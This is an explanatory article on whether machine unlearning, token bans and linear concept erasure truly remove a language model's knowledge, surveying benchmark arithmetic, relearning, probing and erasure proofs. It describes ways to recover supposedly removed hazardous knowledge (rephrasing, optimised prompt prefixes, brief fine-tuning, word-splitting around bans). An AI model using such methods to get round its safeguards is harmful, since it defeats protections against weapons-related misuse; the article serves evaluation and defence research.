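# Whether unlearning or token filtering removes a language model's ability to reason about restricted concepts

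## What can be removed from a language model and how removal is tested

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for changing a trained language model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. It began as a privacy tool, because European data-protection law gives people a right to demand the deletion of their personal data, and retraining a model from scratch for each request would cost too much. Developers have since applied the same techniques to copyrighted books and to knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Others leave such material out of the training data instead.

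Successful removal is fairly easy to define for a phone number but harder to define for a concept. A model that has lost the word for a concept, or the textbook facts about it, may still work out its implications when someone explains it, and may even arrive at the concept unaided. Most published tests measure whether the model still recalls facts, so a good result on them doesn't show whether the model can still reason about the concept.

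### How a language model stores what it learns

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens in one model common in this literature) a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. This lowers the loss −log P(y | x), where x is the text so far and y is what came after it. The model learns grammar, facts about smallpox and the ability to follow an argument through these same small adjustments to the same weights.

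The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and passes a modified vector to the next layer. The vector at a given layer is the model's representation of its input there, and the model uses the final layer's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on a smaller, chosen body of text. A prompt affects the representations while the model processes it but doesn't change the weights. Models can still learn a new definition or task from the prompt alone, which researchers call in-context learning.

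Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find and delete a single fact in a model's weights the way they could an entry in a database.

### Where a developer can intervene

Restricting a model's output is the easiest approach. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning methods, describes a system that uses a classifier to detect prompts about forbidden material, retrieves the closest matching answer from a store of that material, and blocks the answer's key phrases while the model writes. Blocking chosen tokens while a trained model writes is called token suppression. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, and this system has to keep a copy of the material it blocks.

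A developer can also edit the representations while the model runs. One technique uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The developer looks for features that are active on the unwanted text and rarely elsewhere, then sets them to a negative value on every run.

Unlearning usually means changing a model's weights after training. It needs a forget set, which contains the material whose knowledge should be removed, and a retain set of material the model should still know. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the forget set by minimising log P(y | x), which makes the original text less and less probable. Nothing limits how far this can go, so it can wreck the whole model. Developers therefore usually add the ordinary training loss on the retain set, multiplied by a coefficient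 that sets how much preservation counts relative to forgetting.

The remaining option is to filter the training data, leaving out either whole documents (document filtering) or single tokens (token filtering). The model never learns from the excluded material, but the developer has to choose what to exclude before an expensive training run and cannot apply the method to an existing model.

These places overlap in practice. For example, RMU, a widely tested unlearning method, changes the weights to push the representations of hazardous text towards a random direction.

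### Removing knowledge and hiding it

Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intend. Some aim to eliminate the knowledge, while others only restrict the model's output and accept that the model may still encode the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Their example is the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. If the year had instead been 1949, the training text would have said 1949. When unlearning has removed the fact, the resulting weights should not differ predictably between these two cases. Formally, removal is complete when the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) is zero, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. Having the unlearned weights would then not help anyone work out the answer.

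The definition is clean because Deeb and Roger apply it only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. They say that their method does not extend to capabilities such as coding. Zero mutual information may be impossible to achieve, however thorough the deletion, for a concept that follows from other things the model has learned, unlike an arbitrary fact such as a founding year.

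Methods that aim to remove knowledge from a model often hide it instead. Ren and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, to compare a model's representations of three groups: authors it should forget, authors it should keep, and authors it had never seen. Before unlearning, the three groups had similar representations. Afterwards, the kept and never-seen authors were still close together, but the authors to be forgotten had moved far from both. If the model had lost its knowledge of them, their representations should have resembled those of the never-seen authors. Instead, the model had become better at distinguishing them from the other groups, and mixing a question about a forgotten author into an ordinary question also spoiled its answer to the ordinary one. Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent teaches a model to treat the forbidden material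 as a signal to behave as if ignorant.

Hiding and removal can also occur together. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies a tiny artificial network in which every contribution to a feature can be measured. It reports that training the other outputs can weaken a feature internally even when no part of the training targets that feature.

### Four uses of one concept

Vaccination can serve as a harmless stand-in for the concepts that worry developers. A model that should not know about it could still do four separate things.

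A language model could name a concept, for example by writing "vaccination" when given a description of a nurse injecting a child to protect it against measles. It could also recall facts about the concept, such as the year of Edward Jenner's cowpox experiment or the disease that vaccination eradicated.

A model that has lost a concept could still reason with it once a user supplies it. For example, a prompt might explain that deliberately giving someone a weakened germ protects them against the real one, then ask why an outbreak dies out in a town where nearly everyone has had this treatment. To answer, the model needs to follow how an infection passes from person to person, but it needs no stored facts about vaccines.

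Finally, the model could reconstruct the concept without any explanation of it. Suppose the training data still included the observations that people seldom catch measles twice and that milkmaids who had had cowpox escaped smallpox. When asked how to protect a village, the model might then propose giving people cowpox deliberately, an idea Jenner reached from much the same observations.

A method can stop one of these uses without affecting the others. Blocking the word "vaccination" stops little besides the naming, and unlearning Jenner and his dates stops some of the recall. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses an example about animals to explain why the later uses are hard to stop. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail; a tiger is a cat that is also big and striped; a zebra is big and striped, and it gallops. Even if a developer removes "tiger" perfectly, the model keeps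 every part of the concept, because it needs those parts for cats and zebras. If a user then defines the missing animal in the prompt, the model can reason about tigers. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it assumes the model is capable enough to use the definition.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge, even if nobody supplies the definition. They present this as a limit on what unlearning can do for safety but do not measure how often it happens.

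### What a multiple-choice score measures

Many unlearning studies report accuracy on four-option questions, such as those in WMDP, a benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Random guessing gets a quarter of these questions right on average, so scores should be compared with 25% rather than zero.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 65% before unlearning, 28% after it, and 60% after some further training, on a test where chance accuracy is 25%. Unlearning leaves the model with (28 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 7.5% of its above-chance accuracy, which looks like near-total success. The further training restores (60 − 28)/(65 − 28) = 86% of the accuracy that unlearning removed.

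Real results can look similar. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Łucki and colleagues in which a model scored 64.4% on the biology questions of WMDP. Its score fell to 29.9% after RMU and rose to 62.4% after further training on five samples from the retain set. By the same arithmetic, the model kept 12% of its above-chance accuracy after RMU, and the further training recovered 94% of the loss.

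Deeb and Roger compute recovery differently. They divide the unlearned model's raw accuracy after retraining by the original model's raw accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model in the invented example stayed at 65% after retraining, the ratio would be 60/65, or 92%. A model that guessed at random would still score 25/65, or 38%.

The number of questions also matters. Deeb and Roger's held-out sets contain 157 questions each. A model that guesses on a set of that size will score within about seven points of 25% 95% of the time, so a score of 28% is no evidence of surviving knowledge. With 1,300 questions, the margin shrinks to a little over two points, and a score of 28% would suggest that some knowledge survived.

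Test results can also depend on how answers are scored. A scorer can take the most probable of the letters A to D, or let the model write freely and check the text. Feng and colleagues placed an optimised string of tokens in front of the biology questions they gave an unlearned model. The model reached 53.9% when they scored it by letter and 26.3% when they judged what it wrote. The first score would suggest that the knowledge had survived, and the second that it had gone.

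Even a carefully measured score of 28% is consistent with several conditions of the model. The knowledge may be absent, or it may be present but suppressed. The model may have learned to refuse; when written answers are scored, "I can't help with that" counts as an error even if the knowledge is intact. Or unlearning may have damaged the model so badly that it can no longer handle questions of any kind. A score far below 25% would be a separate warning sign, since consistently avoiding the right answer requires some knowledge of it. Follow-up tests can help to separate these conditions. The table shows the results expected when only one condition applies, but real models combine them.

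| What lies behind the low score | Questions on other subjects | The same questions in new wording | A little further training on other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | Normal | Near chance | Stays near chance |
| Suppression | Normal | Sometimes recovers | Often recovers |
| Refusal | Normal | Recovers if the wording no longer sets off the refusal | Often recovers |
| General damage | Low as well | Near chance | Rises on all subjects, or on none |

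For a long time few researchers ran such follow-up tests. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tabulated seventeen earlier works. Nearly all tested forgetting directly, but only one tested the model after further training, two looked for the knowledge inside the model, and none questioned it in another language. More tests have come into use since, but a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, concludes that the design of the recovery test affects the reported outcome.

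### Asking again in other words

Rephrasing the question is the easiest check. A tester can reword it, translate it, turn it into a role-play or cut it short. Ren and colleagues report that, after gradient ascent on TOFU, a model gave a made-up answer to a full question but the correct one when prompted with only part of it. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) makes the general point that a model may pass the standard tests and still reveal the target information when questions are reformulated in such ways. A correct answer to a reformulated question shows that the model can still recall the information, as long as the new wording does not give the answer away.

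A model's failure to answer prompts is weak evidence that its knowledge has been removed. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero after unlearning. Adversarial prompts, hints in the prompt and storing the weights at lower precision did not restore its performance, but further training that updated the weights did.

The opposite mistake is possible when a computer searches for the prompt, because the prompt may supply some of the knowledge it appears to extract from the model. Feng and colleagues estimate that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, and that the answers behind a 55% score on fewer than 1,300 questions need about 1,430, so the string could hold those answers. This is weak evidence that it did, because the search in question had used fewer than ten sample questions. Their experiment provides stronger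 evidence. They trained a small model on the biology test until it had memorised it, used that model to search for a helpful string, and placed the string before the questions to the original model, which had not had this training. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

### Looking inside the model

A linear probe tests for knowledge in a model's internal representations without relying on the model's answers. The tester records the representations for a set of questions with known answers, trains a simple classifier to predict the answers from those vectors, and tries the classifier on new questions. If the classifier succeeds where the model answers incorrectly, the information is present in the representations and later processing keeps it out of the output. A probe does not show whether the model could use that information in an argument.

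A probe's failure to find knowledge is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Probes measure only what the model computes for a particular input, and the weights can store knowledge that doesn't appear in that computation. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models find little, although people have extracted the supposedly missing knowledge from such models with clever prompts.

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tests unlearning in image classifiers by intervening on their representations rather than only reading them. It finds the features tied to a forgotten category, strengthens them while the network runs, and checks whether the classifier recognizes the category again. The classifier did so for most of the twelve unlearning methods examined. Whether this result carries over to concepts in language models is an open question.

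### Training the model a little more

A relearning test briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and measures how fast and how far the lost knowledge comes back. Five examples cannot teach the answers to a thousand questions, so if accuracy across the thousand jumps, the model probably still had the answers. In the invented example, the rise in accuracy from 28% to 60% makes it more likely that the knowledge was suppressed than absent.

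The inference fails if the further training teaches something useful. Feng and colleagues tested this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so had no knowledge of its invented authors. They fine-tuned the model on questions about some of these authors and then tested it on the others. Accuracy on the unseen questions rose significantly, even though facts about one invented person should reveal nothing about another. The model had learned to guess better from regularities in how the benchmark was written. A relearning test therefore needs either a control, in which a model that never had the knowledge gets the same training, or facts chosen so that learning some doesn't help with the rest, as in the split-fact test that Deeb and Roger designed.

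Whether further training restores forgotten material can depend on the training text. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a case in which text on the same topic as the forgotten material restored none of it, while text with the same sentence structure restored it within a few updates. Recovery is also not universal. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), training on part of one forget set recovered little of the rest.

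### Supplying the concept, and the model that never had it

None of the tests so far measures reasoning. To do that, a tester has to put the concept into the prompt and ask for something that follows from it. Lynch and colleagues put general background into the prompt and looked for details it did not contain, which is a test of recall. A prompt that defines vaccination and then asks about the outbreak in the town tests reasoning. If the model succeeds, the removal has not prevented it from using the concept when the prompt supplies it. Success does not show whether unlearning removed anything, because a capable model that had never read about vaccination might also succeed.

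That imaginary model is also the usual standard for true removal. Ren and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model whose outputs are as close as possible to those of a reference model trained from the start without the forget set. This comparison accounts for guessing, since the unlearned model may guess whatever the reference model can. But producing the reference model requires a full training run. Researchers often avoid this by fine-tuning an existing model on invented facts and then trying to remove them. Deeb and Roger warn that this can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is. In their experiments, two of the three techniques performed much better on facts learned through fine-tuning than on facts learned in the original training.

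The reference may also contain the forbidden concept. Bogen and colleagues distinguish the information a model observed in training from the latent information it can derive. If the training text says that Carlos will be at Susan's house on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia, even if every document stating this has been deleted. They add that a broad concept has no natural boundary. Someone who wants a model without Spiderman can delete the copyrighted pictures, but must then decide whether to delete photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and after that comic books in general. Similarly, a developer who wants to remove the idea of vaccination has to decide whether cowpox, milkmaids and the rarity of second attacks of measles belong in the forget set.

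## Forbidding words in a model's output

A developer who wants a language model to stop discussing vaccination could start by blocking that word in its output. Token suppression does this after the model's last layer has run, so it is also a fairly clean test of how much the model's use of a concept depends on the words for it.

### How a token ban works

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the score of token i. To ban a token, the software replaces its score with minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the token's probability becomes zero, and the other probabilities increase so that they still sum to 1.

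Suppose a model has to continue "The nurse gave the child a" and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "vaccine", 0.3 to "jab" and 0.1 to "sticker". If the developer bans "vaccine", dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, raises "jab" to 0.75 and "sticker" to 0.25. *(G)I-DLE* (2025) writes this rule as a conditional probability, P(x | x ∉ B), where B is the set of banned tokens. The ban doesn't change the relative probabilities of the remaining words, so "jab" is still three times as likely as "sticker", and the model will most likely write this synonym instead of "vaccine".

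Developers can also ban a word only partially. *Antislop* (2025), which aims to remove overused words from model prose, gives the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the banned list. The software cuts the word's probability from 0.99 to 0.0099, but the next candidate, "mural", has only 0.0005, so the model still writes "tapestry". That is sensible for style, but a partial ban would be a poor way to restrict a dangerous concept, because the model could still mention the concept where it fits most naturally.

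A model told to avoid a word may still use it, especially if the word was already likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that models broke such an instruction in 5% of samples when the forbidden word's probability started below 0.2, and in 44% when it started at 0.8 or more.

### What a ban leaves open

A model can still write a word when one of its tokens is banned. Vocabularies usually contain several versions of a common word, with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and a model can also build the word from smaller tokens. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) give the example of "unbelievable", which can be one token or the three tokens "un", "bel" and "ievable". They asked ten models to replace marked words in news articles and found that the models sometimes returned the same word built from different tokens. Banning the tokens responsible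 cut these cases to between 0 and 5%, but some models split the word in yet another way.

A developer could also ban the pieces that make up a forbidden word, but other words contain them too. If a ban takes effect halfway through a word, the model is left with a fragment it can no longer complete properly. One remedy is to let the model finish the word, compare it with the list of forbidden words, and go back to the word's first token if it matches.

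*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy on 194 Italian cards from the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a target word without using a list of closely related words. With no restriction, 34% of the descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, obeyed the rules. The backtracking ban raised this to 96%, and banning every token that shared a stem with a forbidden word raised it to 98.5%. The model used synonyms and paraphrases instead, and the target words stayed roughly as easy to guess as before. Under the backtracking ban, the target was among a guessing model's ten most likely tokens for only 17% of the descriptions, compared with 11% when Gemma was merely asked to avoid the words.

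A model can also express a banned word's meaning in another language. Banning the English tokens for "vaccination" still allows "Impfung" and "vacuna". A developer would have to ban the equivalent words in every language in the training data to prevent this.

A word list also covers only the words its writer thought of. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a chatbot whose instructions prohibited poetic language and named particular words. The named words became 9 to 15 times rarer, but the chatbot still used sensory words missing from the list about twice as often as the human participants did. This was one model following instructions, with no mask on its output, but a mask built from the same list would have missed the same words.

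### Finding a secret word inside the network

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied whether a concept is still active inside a model that avoids the word for it. They fine-tuned twenty copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a form of Taboo, each with a known secret word such as "smile". Another model wrote the training conversations, in which a player asked for hints or guessed wrongly. The secret word appeared neither in these conversations nor in the prompt, so each copy had to connect the hints to a word it had learned in its original training. The fine-tuning also taught the copies never to write the word or confirm a correct guess, so they avoided it because of training rather than because a token ban blocked it.

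The researchers examined the model's internal representations in two ways. The logit lens converts an earlier layer's representation into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They applied it at layer 32, averaged the probabilities over the whole reply, and discarded every token the model had written. They also ran a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and looked up the words that matched its most active features. For comparison, they tried several methods that used only the model's output.

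| Method | Copies whose secret word came out in at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% |
| Starting the reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% |
| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% |
| Logit lens, best candidate | 35% |
| Logit lens, five best candidates | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, best candidate | 35% |
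| Sparse autoencoder, five best candidates | 55% |
| Another model guessing from the hints | 95% |

The 75% figure is generous because it allows up to fifty guesses per copy, five for each of ten replies. On a single reply, the logit lens's best candidate was right only 16.5% of the time, though that is still far above chance for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) later examined 21 such models just before each began a reply. It grouped their representations into regions and looked for regions that fine-tuning had added. In 17 of the models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its four closest tokens.

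These models had to keep the word active to give good hints, so finding it inside them is partly a result of the experiment's design. A model that is forbidden to say a word, but whose task doesn't involve the concept, might show no trace of it. The experiment does show that a model can use a concept competently while reliably withholding its name. Some unlearned models follow the same pattern when their late layers suppress an answer computed in the middle layers. Guessing the word from the hints worked best and required no access to the models' internals.

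### Reasoning without "Wait"

Some words seem to mark a step in reasoning more than a subject. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and "Wait" or "Hmm" often comes just before a model checks a result or tries another approach. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the models need these words.

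The researchers collected frequent words of this kind from 32 runs of one model, QwQ-32B, on a mathematics contest. The list included "wait", "hmm", "alternatively", "but", "however", "check" and "maybe". For each model they tested, they searched the vocabulary for every token containing one of the words, removed false matches by hand ("Ohio" contains "oh"), and gave the rest a large negative score. For three sets of American contest problems, in order of difficulty, the table shows accuracy before and after the ban and the change in output length.

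| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5%, 30% shorter | 73.3% → 71.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% → 68.0%, 31% shorter |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0%, 28% shorter | 70.0% → 69.3%, 26% shorter | 59.3% → 62.7%, 23% shorter |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7%, 13% shorter | 81.3% → 83.3%, 16% shorter | 66.7% → 64.4%, 14% shorter |

The ban consistently shortened the output. The changes in accuracy on the two AIME sets are too small to mean much, because each set has 30 problems, so a two-point difference over five runs is three answers out of 150. Accuracy fell more on questions about images. Kimi-VL, a model that reasons about pictures, wrote 40 to 60% less and lost 1.8 to 7.3 points.

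Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt meant to make the models skip the working. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40%, although a smaller token limit may explain part of that drop. The working evidently mattered much more to accuracy than the banned words did. In one example, Qwen3-32B still discarded a false root and checked its solution against both original equations without using any of the banned words. Without the ban, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times.

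Smaller Qwen3 models did worse, losing more than 12 points on AIME 2025. They had learned to reason by distillation, or training on a stronger model's written reasoning, and Wang and colleagues suspect that such models depend on the form of the reasoning they copied. But *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised a similar, shorter list of words in an even smaller distilled model and found minimal loss, with about 1,000 fewer tokens per response. The word lists and problems differed, so it is unclear when a model comes to depend on such words.

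A model that can't write "Wait" can still check its work, because the word usually only marks a check. Training a model against particular words in its written reasoning can likewise lead it to substitute others. But some tokens have no substitute, because other software responds only to that exact token. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces one such failure to software that forces a model's output into a fixed data format by setting the score of every disallowed token to minus infinity. The disallowed tokens included the marker that opens a request to an outside tool, so the models could no longer call tools at all.

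### Accuracy under wider bans

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, went much further and banned the model's first choice at the start of nearly every word. They then took the school mathematics problems each model had solved without the ban and measured what share it could still solve with it. The instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B still solved 93%, and 74% when the software banned its eight likeliest choices at each of these points. The 0.5-billion-parameter model of the same family still solved 6%. Training mattered as well as size. The 32B model without instruction training still solved 59% under the milder ban and 13% under the harsher one.

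The failures look more like a breakdown in writing than missing knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B, which kept only 16%, often repeated a fragment until it ran out of tokens. When the software instead banned tokens in the middle of words, accuracy fell to between 1 and 5% in every model family tested. Programming was nearly impossible under any version of the ban because Python has no synonyms for keywords such as "return".

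Mild word bans may even improve a model's reasoning. Jehu-Appiah (2026), in *Trivial Vocabulary Bans Improve LLM Reasoning More Than Deep Linguistic Constraints*, told six models to avoid certain words while they worked on seven kinds of reasoning task. The models scored 83.0% with no ban, 86.7% with all forms of "to be" banned, and 89.7% with filler words such as "very" and "just" banned. Jehu-Appiah had expected the filler ban to have no effect, and suggests that any constraint that disrupts a model's habitual phrasing can improve its reasoning. Jehu-Appiah proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit every model, since GPT-4o's score fell from 88.9% to 83.3% when "to be" was banned.

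Syllogisms are the most informative case, because an argument of the form "all A are B" seems to depend on the verb "to be". Accuracy was 98.5% with no ban and 97.1% with "to be" banned. The second figure is based on only 70 attempts, compared with 402 for the first, because the analysis kept only first attempts that obeyed the ban, and those may have been on easier problems. Even so, the models could evidently express the logical relation without the verb.

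### What a ban on "vaccination" would stop

A thorough ban on the English tokens for "vaccination" would stop a model from naming the concept in the usual way. The model could still call it a jab, describe the procedure, or name it in Spanish.

Banning a word impairs recall only when that word is the answer. A model could still state that Jenner worked with cowpox and that the procedure eradicated smallpox, but it would have to paraphrase when asked what Jenner introduced. Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate the loss. In experiments by Kamijo and colleagues, scores on one such test fell towards chance because the ban often blocked the letter of the model's chosen answer, so the drop is not evidence that the model lacked knowledge of the subject.

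A capable model should still be able to reason largely as well as before with a concept supplied in the prompt. The ban covers only what the model writes, so a user can put "vaccination" in the prompt and the model can explain in other words why the outbreak dies out. The evidence for this is indirect. The mathematics experiments banned preferred or reflective words, not the name of a concept that the problem needed. The Taboo models used a concept to give hints but didn't have to solve problems with it.

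None of these experiments tests reconstruction. The Taboo models matched descriptions to a word they already knew, which is easier than arriving at an unfamiliar idea. But banning the word "vaccination" doesn't remove what a model knows about cowpox and milkmaids, from which it might work out the idea, and it could propose infecting villagers with cowpox without using the word. The ban could interfere if the model reasons in writing, because each token it writes becomes part of the text it reads at the next step. A small model forced into awkward wording might lose track of its reasoning before it reached the idea.

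## Erasing a concept from internal representations

Banning words from a language model's output leaves the concept in the model's internal representations. Concept erasure edits those representations while the model runs, without changing the weights. It assumes that models encode many concepts in a simple geometric form.

### Concepts as directions

BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in missing words, represents each token as 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space. Points for texts that share a property often lie close together. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) gives an example from summaries of Swiss court decisions in German and French. The summaries' representations form two separate clusters, one for each language, along the line on which they vary most. The direction from one cluster to the other encodes the language of the text.

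A linear classifier measures how far a representation x lies along such a direction w by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, which gives the score w·x. If w has length 1, the edit x′ = x − (w·x)w removes the part of x that lies along w. For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), the score is 3 and the edited point is (3.2, −2.4), which scores 0.6 × 3.2 − 0.8 × 2.4 = 0. After this edit every representation scores zero, so the classifier can't distinguish between them.

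Shrinking a concept's component is not enough to erase the concept, because a new classifier could make up for the shrinkage with larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tested a filter that shrinks a concept's directions without setting them to zero. The new classifier's accuracy, averaged over three language models and seven concepts, was 89.3% with or without the filter.

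Early work chose the directions by hand, for example by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" to get a gender direction. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) removed ten such hand-picked directions from a set of word vectors, and a linear classifier could still tell male-associated from female-associated words 80.7% of the time. When they instead removed ten directions learned from the data, accuracy fell to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

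### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel and colleagues' method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), first trains a linear classifier with weight matrix A to predict the concept. The null space of A is the set of vectors x for which Ax = 0, so the classifier gives them a score of zero. INLP moves every representation to the nearest point in that space.

This stops the first classifier from detecting the concept, but a second one trained on the edited points can often still partly detect it along another direction. INLP therefore trains a new classifier, projects again, and repeats until no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

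After 35 rounds on the word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy on gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this because they had designed the method to stop only linear classifiers. Another type of nonlinear classifier did no better than chance, so one nonlinear test can miss information that another would find.

The method needed 300 classifiers to remove gender from BERT representations of short biographies, and accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.9% to 75.2%.

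### LEACE and the proof behind it

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) replaced the repeated training with a formula. It started from linear guardedness, the condition in which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than a constant guess. The paper showed that this condition holds exactly when the average representation is the same for every value of the concept.

An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the concept. For a yes-or-no concept Z, which equals 1 when the concept is present, the covariance of coordinate X_i with Z is

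Cov(X_i, Z) = P(Z = 1) × (E[X_i | Z = 1] − E[X_i]).

Here E means the average. The covariance is zero exactly when texts with the concept and texts without it have the same average representation.

The proof that a linear classifier can't detect a concept when the averages are equal uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, such as the standard losses for training classifiers, the average loss over many scores is at least the loss at their average score. Suppose someone replaces the representation of every text about vaccination with the average representation of those texts, and does the same for all other texts. A linear classifier's average score is its score on the average representation, so this replacement can't increase its expected loss. If the two averages are equal, the classifier now receives the same input every time and can do no better than a constant guess, so it couldn't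 have done better on the original representations either. The proof doesn't apply to a nonlinear classifier because the average of its scores can differ from its score on the average representation.

The LEACE formula makes the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

The formula first subtracts μ, the average of all representations, from x. The matrix W then "whitens" the result, rescaling it so that the data have equal variance in every direction. P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from x. This edit makes the smallest average squared change to x of any edit that achieves linear guardedness by multiplying x by a matrix and adding a constant.

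The edit can be very small. LEACE removed part of speech from BERT by deleting 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common label. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a simpler method, deleting the direction between the group averages, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relationships between words less.

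### Four points that linear erasure leaves untouched

Linear guardedness can leave a label fully recoverable, as a data set of four points shows. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have label A, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have label B. The points for each label average to (0, 0), so each coordinate has zero covariance with the label. LEACE therefore leaves all four points unchanged. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every A and −1 for every B, so it identifies the label.

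Even a linear rule can get three of the four points right by choosing A whenever the coordinates add up to more than 1. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem covers convex losses and accuracy is not one. A linear classifier trained on a standard convex loss would make the same guess for every point. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly warns that a linear score can still be useful for ranking when the averages are equal, as measured by AUROC, which is how well a score ranks examples with a concept above those without it (0.5 is chance).

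A neural network can recover the label without multiplying the coordinates. Many networks use the function ReLU(z), which returns z if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) equals 2 for both A points and 0 for both B points. One layer can therefore make the hidden label readable by a linear classifier.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports this pattern in DINOv2, an image model. It used LEACE at layer 9 to erase information about an image's background, while all the model's weights remained trainable. A new linear classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.59 at that layer, but a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98, and linear classifiers could identify the background again within two layers. The averages for the different backgrounds matched, but the points spread around them in different directions, much as the A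 and B points lie on different diagonals.

Belrose and colleagues left open whether training could get around linear erasure by encoding a concept nonlinearly. The DINOv2 result suggests that it can, at least in an image model. Further training can also move information into directions that an existing projection doesn't cover. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026), which studies how to transmit data without sensitive attributes, therefore recalculates its LEACE projections every five passes through the training data.

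### Amnesic probing

A classifier can find information in a model's representations that the model never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a model uses a property by erasing it and measuring whether the model's predictions got worse. The researchers used INLP to remove grammatical and other properties from BERT's final representations, then had BERT predict words from what remained.

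They ran two controls. The first removed the same number of directions at random, since any large deletion might reduce accuracy. The second supplied the erased property again as an explicit label and trained the word-prediction step to use it. If accuracy recovered, losing that property could explain the earlier drop. The table shows word-prediction accuracy when the original word was visible in BERT's input, which is why the starting figures are so high.

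| Property | Directions removed | Before | Random removal | Property erased | Property supplied again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
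| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

Erasing broad part of speech gave the clearest result. It lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than five. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, erasure lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. The result for grammatical relations shows little, because removing 738 random directions was enough to eliminate almost all accuracy. Accuracy in the last column can exceed the original partly because the control includes extra training.

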